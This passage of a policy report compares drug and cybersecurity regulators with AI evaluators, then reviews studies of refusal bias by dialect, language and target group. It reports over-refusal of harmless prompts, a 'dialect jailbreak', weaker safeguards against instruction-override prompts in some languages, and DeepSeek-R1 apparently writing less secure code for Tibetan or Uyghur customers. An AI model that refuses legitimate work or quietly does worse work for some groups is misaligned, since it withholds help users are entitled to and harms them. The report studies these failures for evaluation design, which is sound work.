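The main argument against this is that too much supply can also cause deaths. GAO noted that prescription painkillers caused almost 17,000 overdose deaths in 2011, after years in which DEA had approved large increases in opioid quotas. Wosińska replies that quotas restrict supply to patients and dealers alike, and credits prescription monitoring and action against corrupt clinics for most of the later fall in inappropriate use. That seems a good argument for better-targeted controls, whichever agency runs them. It is less clear that the FDA would resist pressure from patients and manufacturers to set quotas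 too high.

### Buprenorphine and the wholesalers

Buprenorphine is an opioid, but it reduces craving and lowers the risk of a fatal overdose. It belongs to Schedule III, so the DEA sets no quota for it. Pharmacies can still have none in stock, partly because of a different control.

Federal rules require wholesalers to look for suspicious orders from pharmacies, meaning orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and report them to DEA. The rules set no numerical threshold, so wholesalers choose their own. They have strong reasons to choose low ones. The three largest agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle claims that they had ignored signs of opioid abuse, while a wholesaler that wrongly blocks an order loses little more than a sale.

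Meanwhile, health officials and Congress were trying to get buprenorphine to more people. In December 2022 Congress abolished the special permission that doctors had needed to prescribe it for addiction, a change DEA publicly supported. But a pharmacy that takes on many new patients will order more buprenorphine, which is the pattern that a wholesaler's software is set to detect.

Kazerouni and colleagues (2021) measured the result in *Pharmacy-related buprenorphine access barriers*. They telephoned 921 pharmacies in counties with many overdose deaths and asked about filling a buprenorphine prescription. One in five said they would not dispense it, and independent pharmacies refused more often than chains.

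The calls do not show how many pharmacies refused because of controls on orders, since some pharmacists distrust addiction patients or doubt that a prescription is genuine. But interviews in rural Kentucky support the link to DEA. Pharmacists there told Cooper and colleagues (2020) that they limited buprenorphine because they believed the agency capped their opioid sales. Their fear of enforcement had some basis. In 2019 DEA suspended the licence of a West Virginia pharmacy partly because of its buprenorphine sales, and a federal judge lifted the suspension later that year.

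National figures fit the idea that prescribing was not the only obstacle. Chua and colleagues (2024) found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the number of clinicians prescribing buprenorphine rose by about a quarter in the year after Congress stopped requiring special permission to prescribe it, but the number of patients filling prescriptions hardly changed. Low pharmacy stocks are one possible reason, but many people with an addiction never seek treatment, and new prescribers may have taken over existing patients.

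So far, agencies have tried to fix the problem mostly through advice. In 2024, DEA and the health department asked wholesalers to re-examine their thresholds so that patients could get buprenorphine without delay. DEA proposed a new rule on suspicious orders in 2020, but it was still not final when Wosińska and Graham wrote in July 2026. Until the rule is final, a wholesaler that raises its threshold takes a legal risk for the benefit of patients.

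The thresholds have benefits besides catching illegal sales. Wosińska and Graham note that they make it hard for hospitals to stockpile Schedule II drugs at the first sign of a shortage. Such stockpiling would make the shortage worse for everyone else. A better rule would keep that effect while letting a growing addiction clinic's pharmacy order what it needs.

### Vioxx and the two offices inside the FDA

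The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. The agency's Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve medicines and what warnings they should carry, while its Office of Drug Safety looked for harm once patients were taking them. Both offices belonged to the same centre within the agency.

In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Well under 1% of each group had a heart attack, and Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA could not order a new warning, so it negotiated with Merck until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a second trial in which 46 people on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo.

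Two months later David Graham, a scientist in the Office of Drug Safety, told a Senate committee that superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. Graham had studied the records of 1.4 million patients at a large health provider and found a higher risk of heart disease among those taking the drug, especially at high doses. FDA leaders described the dispute as ordinary scientific review.

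Even if Graham was right about the pressure, it cannot explain most of the harm, because he finished the study only weeks before Merck withdrew the drug. The earlier delay was due more to uncertainty about the first trial and to the FDA's weak powers over Merck.

Two reviews in 2006 found a broader problem. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006) examined four other medicines and concluded that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about risks discovered after approval. The Office of Drug Safety could only advise the Office of New Drugs, which had about seven times as many staff. The safety staff sometimes did not know what had become of their recommendations. In one case managers did not let them present their analysis to the outside experts discussing the drug. The Office of Drug Safety and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years.

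The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, reached similar conclusions in *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006). It recommended putting someone from the safety office on the team that reviews each new drug and giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. Some senators worried that officials who had approved a drug might be slow to admit a mistake and wanted an independent centre for drugs already on the market, but Congress did not create one.

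The law Congress passed in 2007 mainly gave the FDA more power over drug companies. It let the agency require new safety studies, order changes to warnings and impose conditions on how doctors prescribe a risky drug. It also told the FDA to build a system that could search the health records of 100 million people for signs of harm. The FDA itself changed the relationship between the two offices, which signed an agreement in 2009 that gave the safety office a formal share in decisions. To judge whether these changes worked, researchers could compare how long the FDA took to act on similar warning signs before and after 2007.

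### Who pays, who notices and who can act

In all three cases, the people who noticed a problem usually lacked the power to correct it.

| Case | Who bears the cost | Who is well placed to notice | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota too low or too late | Patients without medicine | FDA, hospitals and pharmacists | DEA |
| Threshold for buprenorphine too strict | People with an opioid addiction | Pharmacists and prescribers | Wholesalers; DEA, by clarifying its rules |
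| Warning about Vioxx too weak | Patients who had heart attacks | Safety office and outside researchers | Merck; the approval office, with limited powers before 2007 |

The quota case supports the worry about separate agencies most directly, because the FDA was responsible for dealing with shortages while the DEA controlled one way to end them. Even there, separation probably prolonged or worsened shortages more often than it caused them. The Vioxx case is a reason not to assume that a merger would help, because the safety staff worked in the same centre as the people who ignored them.

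Of the three drug cases, buprenorphine is the most similar to AI. Like a drug wholesaler, an AI developer decides for itself how cautious to be, under pressure from whoever punishes the more visible mistake. If a misuse evaluator publicises every harmful answer and nobody counts the legitimate requests that a model refuses, the developer has reason to refuse too much, and scientists and others may lose help. Counting those refusals would only partly solve the problem. The agencies in the drug cases often had reports of the harm, so whoever counts the refusals would also need a way to make the developer or the misuse evaluator respond.

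## What happened when cybersecurity and privacy had different regulators?

Cybersecurity bodies protect computer systems from attack, and privacy authorities protect personal information. Their goals usually align, since the theft of a customer file is a failure of both security and privacy. But they conflict when investigators need personal information to find attackers. A hacked company may also have to report to both regulators. European governments have tried to fix these problems without merging the two kinds of regulator.

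### What the WHOIS records held

People buy web addresses such as example.com from companies called registrars. Until 2018 most registrars, or the registries that run endings such as .org, published the buyer's name, postal address, email address and telephone number in a directory called WHOIS, along with technical details such as the registration date. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, required this in its contracts. Some buyers used a proxy service that entered its own details instead.

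Criminals often register hundreds of domains at once so that they can switch when security companies block one. They also tend to reuse an email address or an invented name. An investigator who found one phishing site (a fake page that collects passwords) could search WHOIS for the same details and block the other domains, sometimes before the criminals had used them. A false name worked as well as a real one if the criminals reused it. *ICANN GDPR and WHOIS Users Survey* (Piscitello, 2018) found that 84% of responding investigators used WHOIS records to connect domains to an attack or other crime.

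The directory also exposed honest owners. Someone who ran a personal website could have their home address published, and spammers and fraudsters could collect it. Moynihan (2024) recounts in *Trends in the Transposition Journey of Art 28 of NIS2* that privacy advocates and regulators regularly objected. Greimann (2018), who worked for the registrar Key-Systems, argued that WHOIS had violated the privacy of millions of owners and was "illegal to begin with".

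### Eight days in May 2018

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. ICANN did not issue its instructions to domain registrars and registries until 17 May 2018, eight days before the law took effect. Registrars and registries had to hide the personal details of domain owners in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and could choose whether to hide other owners' details.

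*From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (Lu, Liu and colleagues) measured the result using 1.2 billion records from 2018 and 2019. Of 143 large registrars and registries, 124 came to hide European owners' details consistently, and only two registrars had done so at scale before ICANN's instructions. Of those 124, 88 had enough records to compare European owners with others, and 80 of the 88 hid both groups' details. European owners held only about 12% of the domains in the data. A large registrar told the researchers that it was hard to work out within a week which records the law covered, so hiding them all was the safest choice.

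The registrars were in much the same position as the wholesalers who limited buprenorphine. They risked a large fine for publishing too much data and faced little penalty for hiding too much. But separate regulation was only part of the cause. ICANN had two years to prepare, during which privacy and security authorities could have agreed on clear guidance, and a merged regulator might have been just as late.

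Investigators could still ask a registrar for the hidden details. One investigator told Piscitello about requests concerning 20 malicious domains. Eighteen got no answer, one got the data after six weeks, and for the other the registrar asked for an official letter.

### Did crime increase?

Krebs on Security (2018), a cybercrime news site, predicted a noticeable increase in crime, particularly phishing. Greimann expected crime to become harder to detect but not more common.

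Far more investigators reported slower work than reported an increase in crime. In Piscitello's survey, four months after the change, 89% said it took longer to deal with attacks and abuse. Only 47% had seen more of them, while 52% had seen no change. Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson (2021) report in a follow-up, *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS*, that about two-thirds of respondents were less able to detect malicious domains.

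Two industry groups that fight online abuse ran both surveys and wanted ICANN to restore access. They received 327 responses in 2018 and 277 in 2021, from mailing lists they estimated to reach at least 2,500 people each time. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to reply. Piscitello gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample.

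Counts of abuse did not rise as predicted. *90 Days of GDPR* (2018), by the security company Recorded Future, found that spam stayed at about 85% of all email between May and August 2018, while registrations of new domains fell slightly. John Levine replied in *GDPR Didn't Affect Spam?* (CircleID, 2018) that spam volume was the wrong measure. Spammers send most of their messages from hijacked computers, and they may need fewer domains if fewer of their sites are detected. Levine thought the relevant question was whether the law had made it harder to detect and stop harm, and said nobody yet had the data to answer it.

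Tajalizadehkhoob and Weinstein (2022), in *The Last Four Years in Retrospect*, also found a decline over a longer period, from October 2017 to January 2022, in the number of domains on several lists of known threats. Much of the decline came from one organisation's data on spam. Both researchers worked for ICANN, which had written the instructions to hide the records.

These lists contain only the domains somebody has detected, so they are a poor test of a change that makes detection harder. Suppose criminals register 1,000 domains and investigators find 80% of them, so the lists show 800. If criminals then register 1,100 and investigators find only 70%, the lists show 770. Measured abuse has fallen by about 4% while real abuse has risen by 10%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published counts cannot rule it out.

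Other influences on crime may also be larger than the effect of hiding the records. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied about 28,000 domains that criminals had registered for phishing. Each dollar off the registration price was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and strict rules on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. The speed of takedowns made little difference, perhaps because phishers can collect enough passwords in a short time. These are correlations from after 2018, so they do not measure the effect of hiding the records, but they show how a change in prices could conceal it. ICANN's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies* (2026) describes growth in domain threats during 2025, which is difficult to attribute to hiding the records for the same reason.

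Researchers have found substitutes for some of the missing data. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that WHOIS and its successor gave registration dates for only 62.4% of a set of phishing domains, and that other public sources supplied many of the missing dates. Those sources rarely identify a domain's owner, however. Lu and colleagues found that 35 of 51 security papers that used WHOIS relied on fields that registrars now had to hide.

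The evidence that redaction slowed investigations is fairly good, but its effect on the amount of crime is unknown. Researchers could test the effect of redaction at the eight registrars that hid only European details by comparing how long malicious domains with European and non-European owners stayed online before and after May 2018. However, criminals can give any address they like and might have started to choose European ones.

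Innocent domain owners may also have suffered. In Piscitello's survey, 38% of respondents said they had begun to block more crudely, for example by blocking every address with a certain ending. Some said they could no longer tell a criminal's site from an honest one that criminals had taken over. Wrongly blocking an honest site is like an AI model's false refusal, and neither a count of malicious domains nor a check on privacy compliance would detect it.

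### The repair in Article 28

In December 2022 the European Union adopted NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that tries to restore some of what investigators lost. Article 28 covers registries and companies that sell domains in the EU, including those based elsewhere. It requires them to:

- collect the owner's name, email address and telephone number, and have procedures to verify the information;
- publish details that are not personal data, such as a company's name;
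- give personal details to people with a lawful, justified request, and reply within 72 hours.

The directive makes this collection a legal obligation, so registrars have a clear basis for it under privacy law. It leaves privacy authorities in place and settles the conflict in advance, whereas ICANN and the registrars had to settle it in eight days.

Identity checks alone may reduce domain abuse. Denmark's registry verifies who registers .dk addresses. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found 168 abused .dk domains over three months and classified only 15 as registered for malicious purposes. But criminals can register domains elsewhere, so the figures do not show that the checks reduced crime overall.

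Article 28 only partly fixes the problem. It gives access to "specific" records on request, which does not clearly let an investigator search millions of records for one email address. The time limit is also too long for some attacks. One investigator told Piscitello that phishing attacks now lasted an hour at most.

National governments were also slow to apply it. Moynihan found that only four of the 27 member states had put Article 28 into national law by the October 2024 deadline. Some of the laws and drafts differed considerably. For example, Belgium added a 24-hour limit for emergencies, and Portugal's draft left out a duty to publish disclosure policies. Moynihan warns that companies could choose to operate where enforcement is weakest.

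### One breach, two reports

A single cyberattack can require reports to a security authority under NIS2 and a privacy authority under the GDPR. NIS2 requires a report when an incident causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. The GDPR requires one for any breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

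Many incidents therefore go to only one authority. A factory that loses a day's production but no personal data reports to the security authority. A clinic that emails a few patients' test results to the wrong address will probably report only to the privacy authority.

Suppose attackers shut down an electricity company's control systems, and two days later the company discovers that they also copied customer records. Both laws require companies to report without undue delay, so the deadlines are the latest permitted times.

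| Time | What the company learns | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 09:00 | Attackers have shut down its control systems | |
| Tuesday 2 June, 09:00 | | Send the security authority an early warning (24 hours) |
| Wednesday 3 June, 15:00 | Attackers have copied customer records | |
| Thursday 4 June, 09:00 | | Send the security authority a fuller notification (72 hours) |
| Saturday 6 June, 15:00 | | Notify the privacy authority (72 hours after discovering the data breach) |
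| Saturday 4 July | | Send the security authority a final report (one month after the fuller notification) |

The company must also tell its customers if the breach puts them at high risk.

Some of this duplication is useful. The security authority wants to know how the attackers got in and whether they could attack others, while the privacy authority wants to know whose data they took and what could happen to those people. But the same few employees may have to write both reports while still trying to restore the electricity supply. Under NIS2, governments should make sure that reporting does not divert staff from handling the incident.

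The directive also requires a security authority to inform the privacy authority if it finds that a company's violation could involve a reportable data breach. If the privacy authority then fines the company, the security authority cannot also fine it for the same conduct, but can still order it to fix the problem.

### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single website for these reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* summarises the idea as "report once, share many". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the site and forward each report to the right national authorities.

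According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the proposal would keep NIS2's thresholds and deadlines but relax the GDPR's. Companies would have 96 hours to notify the privacy authority, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk. The electricity company could then wait until Sunday afternoon, and might not have to notify the privacy authority at all. The privacy authority would no longer learn of some smaller breaches.

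Governments did not agree on the website in the first half of 2026. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several thought it was too complex and could put national security at risk. A website holding reports of unrepaired weaknesses from across Europe would be a valuable target for attackers. Cyprus, which chaired the governments' negotiations, proposed that ENISA set up an information point on reporting instead. More than a dozen states, including Germany and France, supported the compromise.

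CENTR, an association of European domain registries, also disputes how much the website would help. It argues that companies usually report to authorities in only one country, so the website would mainly help a limited number of companies, most of them based outside the EU. A national website could give other companies much the same benefit, and NIS2 already encourages governments to create one.

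### Britain's memorandum

On 12 September 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, signed a memorandum with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. Lewis Silkin's *What does the new ICO and NCSC cybersecurity MoU mean in practice* (2023) explains that both agencies are often involved in the same incident. The ICO can fine companies for poor security, so they might hesitate to tell the NCSC what went wrong.

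The memorandum is meant to remove that fear. The NCSC promises not to share what a company tells it in confidence without the company's consent. The ICO may reduce a fine if the company engaged with the NCSC, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC*. The two agencies also agree to cooperate on security standards and guidance, and to avoid conflicts when they work on the same incident.

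Britain's NCSC promises companies confidentiality, whereas EU rules sometimes require a security authority to inform the privacy authority. Confidentiality should encourage companies to ask for help early, but it also means the NCSC may know about a breach that the ICO does not. Companies are still legally required to notify the ICO themselves, so the arrangement depends on their doing so.

The memorandum is not legally binding, but the ICO has since acted in line with it. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack. It had provisionally set the fine at £6.09 million, and cited the company's cooperation with the NCSC and others as one reason for reducing it. One case does not show that companies now ask for help sooner. Figures on how quickly they contacted the NCSC before and after the memorandum would be better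 evidence.

The ICO evidently thought the agreement was worth repeating, since it later announced a similar one with the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime (ICO, 2024).

### Why keep a privacy regulator independent?

A merger could simplify reporting and remove the need for such agreements, but it could also weaken a check on the security services. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, so if the ICO joined the NCSC, the regulator that protects personal information would answer to an organisation that secretly collects it.

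EU law treats the independence of privacy authorities as essential. The Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, and under NIS2 a shared reporting website must not affect the independence of privacy authorities.

In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that oversees how EU bodies use personal information, ordered the police agency Europol to delete data about people with no established link to crime. A department inside Europol would have found it much harder to give that order. But within six months the EU had changed the law to let Europol keep much of the data. The supervisor's independence allowed it to object and to restrain Europol temporarily, but lawmakers made the final decision.

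Privacy regulators also have less power over intelligence agencies than over police. The GDPR does not cover national security, and in Britain a minister can certify that a national security exemption from data protection law applies. Other bodies, such as the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, do much of the checking of British intelligence agencies. The argument for independence is therefore strongest where the privacy regulator has a legal right to see what the security body does. A fairness evaluator would need the same right before it could check classified AI tests.

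WHOIS shows what an independent privacy regime can achieve. Privacy regulators objected to the directory for years while ICANN kept it public, and registrars hid the records only when the GDPR threatened them with large fines. A merged regulator that prioritized catching criminals might have left millions of people's home addresses online.

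## What do separate tests miss in the same AI model?

Drug and cybersecurity regulators often lacked information or powers that another agency held. But two AI evaluators could have all the access they want, test the same model competently, and still miss a failure that arises from a combination neither tried.

Suppose a misuse tester sends a model harmful requests, 95% of them in standard English and 5% in a dialect. The model refuses 98% of the requests in standard English and 70% of those in the dialect. As before, *r(g,h)* is the refusal rate for group *g* and request type *h*, and the tester reports the average:

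R(harmful) = 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

If the threshold is 95%, the model passes. A fairness tester then sends harmless requests in both kinds of English, finds that the model refuses 3% in each, and also passes the model.

| | Standard English | Dialect | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 70% | Average of 96.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 3% | Difference of 0 |

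A crossed test would compare harmful requests in the two kinds of English and show that the model helps 15 times as often in the dialect (30%) as in standard English (2%). The refusal rate in the dialect could fall to 38% before the average refusal rate dropped below the passing threshold.

Researchers have found parts of this pattern in real models. But few of their experiments cover both harmless and harmful requests, and most concern hate speech, privacy or ordinary crime rather than weapons.

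### Stating an identity and writing in dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked whether a model reacts to what users say about themselves or to how they write. They took the openings of 2,219 harmless Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and had two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, complete them.

In half of the prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other half, the user gave no personal details and wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English (Singlish) or standard English.

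Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 of about 13,200 sentences, but only 38 of those were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt.

| What Gemma received | Evasions | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 | 29% |
| User says he is white or Singaporean (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
| Instruction in African American Vernacular English | 116 | 5% |
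| Instruction in standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 16 | 0.7% |

The most convincing result comes from changing a single word in the user's stated identity. Haq and Saldías estimate that replacing "white" with "Black" raised the chance of a refusal or evasion by 7.5 percentage points, after adjusting for the difficulty of each sentence. Some chatbots store facts about their users, so a person who mentions their race once could get worse service in later conversations without knowing why.

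The evidence about dialect is weaker. Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which dialect slips past a model's safeguards. But when prompts didn't state the user's identity, Gemma evaded slightly more often in African American Vernacular English than in standard English, and clearly less often only in Singlish. Evasions were much less common when prompts didn't introduce the user than when they did. Even the white and Singaporean introductions led to evasions about a fifth of the time, so any introduction may have confused a small model about which text to complete. Testing a prompt that gave the user's job but no race would help settle this.

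Dialect also changed the content of the answers. When the sentence was about a former congressman convicted of corruption, both models gave vague replies about things like "legal trouble" to users who said they were Black or Singaporean, but told users who wrote in dialect that he had gone to prison. A count of refusals would miss this difference, and people could reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

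Haq and Saldías used no malicious requests, so their results fill only the half of the table for harmless requests. They did not test whether dialect would also get a user more help with something dangerous.

### Refusals in English but not in Swahili

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) found a sharper contrast between languages. The researchers wrote 50 unfinished sentences, such as one about what a certain kind of person "is known for", and filled in the names of many social groups to make 4,900 English prompts. They machine-translated the prompts into Swahili and asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to complete all of them in both languages.

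GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language. The sentences were neutral, so all 169 refusals were false. Of these, 104 concerned race or ethnicity.

The overall refusal rate was 3.4%, but the refusals were unevenly distributed. The paper gives a refusal rate of 17.8% for "Black person", which is impossible with 50 sentences because each refusal adds 2 percentage points. The figure does match 30 of the 169 refusals, so it may be that term's share of the total. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 sentences about a Black person, or 60%.

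Zhang and colleagues think that GPT-5.2's refusals depend more on particular English words than on meaning. None of the 169 prompts led to a refusal in Swahili. Translation errors may have contributed to this, since native speakers found that the software had got the names of some groups wrong, but errors would have to affect nearly all of the prompts to explain the result.

Refusals can also distort a fairness score. A judge model flagged stereotypes in 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English completions about race and ethnicity and 51.2% of the Swahili ones. The paper's statistics imply about 600 such prompts in each language. If the judge model counted the 104 refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English prompts that GPT-5.2 answered was about 47%, and the gap between the languages shrinks from 12 points to about 4. A fairness tester who does not count refusals separately could mistake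 them for answers without stereotypes.

The stereotypes also changed with the language. When asked to complete a sentence about what people would think of a successful woman, Gemini wrote "bossy or difficult" in English. In Swahili, it wrote that she had perhaps been lucky or had help. Removing the first stereotype from the model's English answers would not necessarily affect the second.

Other researchers have found smaller differences. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, cites one study in which refusals of harmless prompts did not differ clearly between English and African languages. It also cites a study in which language affected harmful output in long conversations but not in single requests. A tester who sends one message at a time could therefore miss a gap that real users would encounter.

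### Harmful requests in ten languages

The Singapore-led project described earlier produced the results in the other half of the table. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions.

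Speakers of each language judged whether the replies were safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The share was slightly lower in most languages than in English, and in every language it was within about 10 to 15 points of the English figure.

The gap between languages varied in size and direction by type of harm. When prompts tried to override the model's instructions, only about half of the replies in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other. Averaging over all five harms partly cancels out these gaps, so a tester who compared languages but pooled the harms would still understate the problem.

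The project also shows how easily testers could mismeasure such gaps. When the institutes tried using a third model as judge, its verdicts differed from those of the human judges on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. A program that searches for standard refusal phrases might also miss polite refusals, because the models tended to avoid a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi.

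A model can also appear safe in a language because it works poorly in that language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, finds that refusal rates cannot distinguish a model with good safeguards from one that is too weak in the language to help anyone. In the ten-language project, some Telugu replies were incomprehensible. If developers improve a model's Telugu but not its safeguards in that language, the model could become more useful to criminals as well as to everyone else.

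The institutes mostly ran each test once, on two models that are now old, and they call their findings indicative. They also found that over 80% of the differences between English and other languages came from what the models wrote rather than from how strictly different people judged it.

### Whom does a refusal protect?

So far *g* has stood for the person who writes the request, but it can also stand for the people the request would harm. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for abusive requests, such as one for an essay arguing that a group should not hold important jobs. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which are now old.

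The models refused most often when the target group was transgender people, Mexicans or Jewish people, and least often when it was men, women, Americans, Canadians, French people or Taoists. These patterns held across the models with a few exceptions. The clearest was GPT-4o, whose refusal rate did not differ significantly by gender.

Abuse of a persecuted minority arguably does more damage than abuse of a powerful majority, which could justify the results for Americans but not those for women, who were among the least protected groups. The unevenness may also have arisen because the developers' training examples contained more abuse of some groups than of others, but Khorramrouz and Levy did not examine the training data.

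In tests of combined identities, adding a transgender identity to a less protected nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate considerably, while adding "men" or "women" to a more protected one usually lowered it. A tester who checks nationality and gender separately therefore can't always predict how the model treats people described by both.

Their software reliably separated refusals from other replies but was poor at distinguishing full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer. The comparison of refusal rates is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison of how fully the models helped.

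*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines harmful and harmless prompts and shows that raw refusal rates can mislead. Some groups appear more often in the toxic part of a test than in the harmless part, so a model will refuse more prompts about them even if it treats every group alike. After adjusting for this, the audit found gaps of up to 1.16% in Llama 3 8B and 2.16% in Teuken, a European model. Differences were larger in small and regional models than in the most advanced ones.

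In the same audit, Llama 3 8B showed the opposite failure when it refused to respond to a user's statement that Judaism was their heritage and identity. A model that reacts strongly to a group's name could block both abuse of Jews and a harmless remark by a Jewish user. A misuse tester would see only the blocked abuse, which a fairness tester using only harmless prompts would miss.

### Less secure code for Tibet

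Some failures would not appear in any table of refusals. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer, which had no bearing on the work. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 replies.

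When the prompt had no added description, 19% of the replies contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. Among 121 descriptions, some will have high figures by chance, so the pattern across several politically sensitive groups is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

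In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The model repeatedly produced sites with severe flaws, including one that let anyone open the administrator's page. A similar request for a football fan club led to much milder flaws.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, it often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning.

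A crossed test of refusals would catch the Falun Gong cases but not the insecure code, because the model answered those requests. A security tester who used ordinary tasks would record the 19% and have no reason to mention Tibet. A fairness tester might ask the model to describe Tibetans, but would be unlikely to check software for security flaws. Someone testing for political slant would probably ask political questions rather than request code. Yet the insecure code could make a factory or power station easier to attack because of who owns it.

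CrowdStrike says it does not know the cause. It thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely and suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things in general. Testing this hypothesis would require DeepSeek's training records. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from publicity about insecure code, but it did publish its method and list of descriptions.

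### Does fixing one harm make another worse?

If two evaluators each demand improvements, a developer might satisfy one at the expense of the other. The usual evidence for this is older work on small models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained them on a public collection of people's choices between pairs of answers.

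After training, the models failed to recognise about 40% of immoral acts, down from 56.8%. But they agreed with more than 80% of stereotypical statements, up from less than 40%. The amount of toxic language hardly changed.

The design of the tests could explain this apparent trade between ethics and fairness. The stereotype test asked the models whether they agreed with biased statements, so "yes" was always the wrong answer. The ethics test asked whether immoral acts were against human morality, so "yes" was always right. A model that just learned to say "yes" more often would do worse on the stereotype test and better on the ethics test. Li and colleagues suspect that training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the stereotype result. Adding innocent acts to the ethics test would show whether the improvement was real.

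Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one kind of bias in a model affects other kinds. They applied four methods of reducing bias to ten small models, each time targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession. After each of the 160 experiments, they measured all four kinds of bias with a score that combines fairness and the ability to write coherently.

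The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of the experiments, while scores for the other kinds of bias became significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 checks. Some of that decline happened because the models became less coherent, which also lowers the score, and not because they became less fair. The methods were also rather weak, as three of the four reduced the targeted stereotypes in fewer than half of their runs.

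Chand and colleagues did not test misuse, and they suggest that others study whether preventing other harms has similar side effects. Their results make it plausible that work on fairness could weaken a safeguard against misuse, or that work on such a safeguard could make a model less fair, but they are not direct evidence of either.

There is better evidence that safety training causes false refusals. *PowerBench* cites two established tests in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025) found one reason in models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Safety training had partly taught these models to refuse regardless of what the user asked, making them more likely to produce the opening words of a refusal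 even when the prompt was random text.

The same experiments show that a model's average score can hide weakness on one subject as easily as weakness in one language. Tran and colleagues sent several models 4,488 harmful prompts, divided equally among 66 categories. Safety training had raised the models' overall scores, but most of the models remained weak on adult content. The one model that was safe on every topic was less helpful than the model its developers had started from.

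The trade-off is sometimes less severe. For example, Anthropic's system prompt for Fable 5.1 added few false refusals, although the published average does not show whether those refusals mainly affect certain groups.

### Who pays for safety training?

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, came closest to a full crossed test. They compared four open models with altered versions that no longer tended to refuse, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each language they measured two effects of the safeguards:

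- protection, which is how much the safeguards reduced unsafe replies to harmful requests;
- cost, which is how often a judge model found the altered version's reply more helpful when the request was harmless but sounded sensitive.

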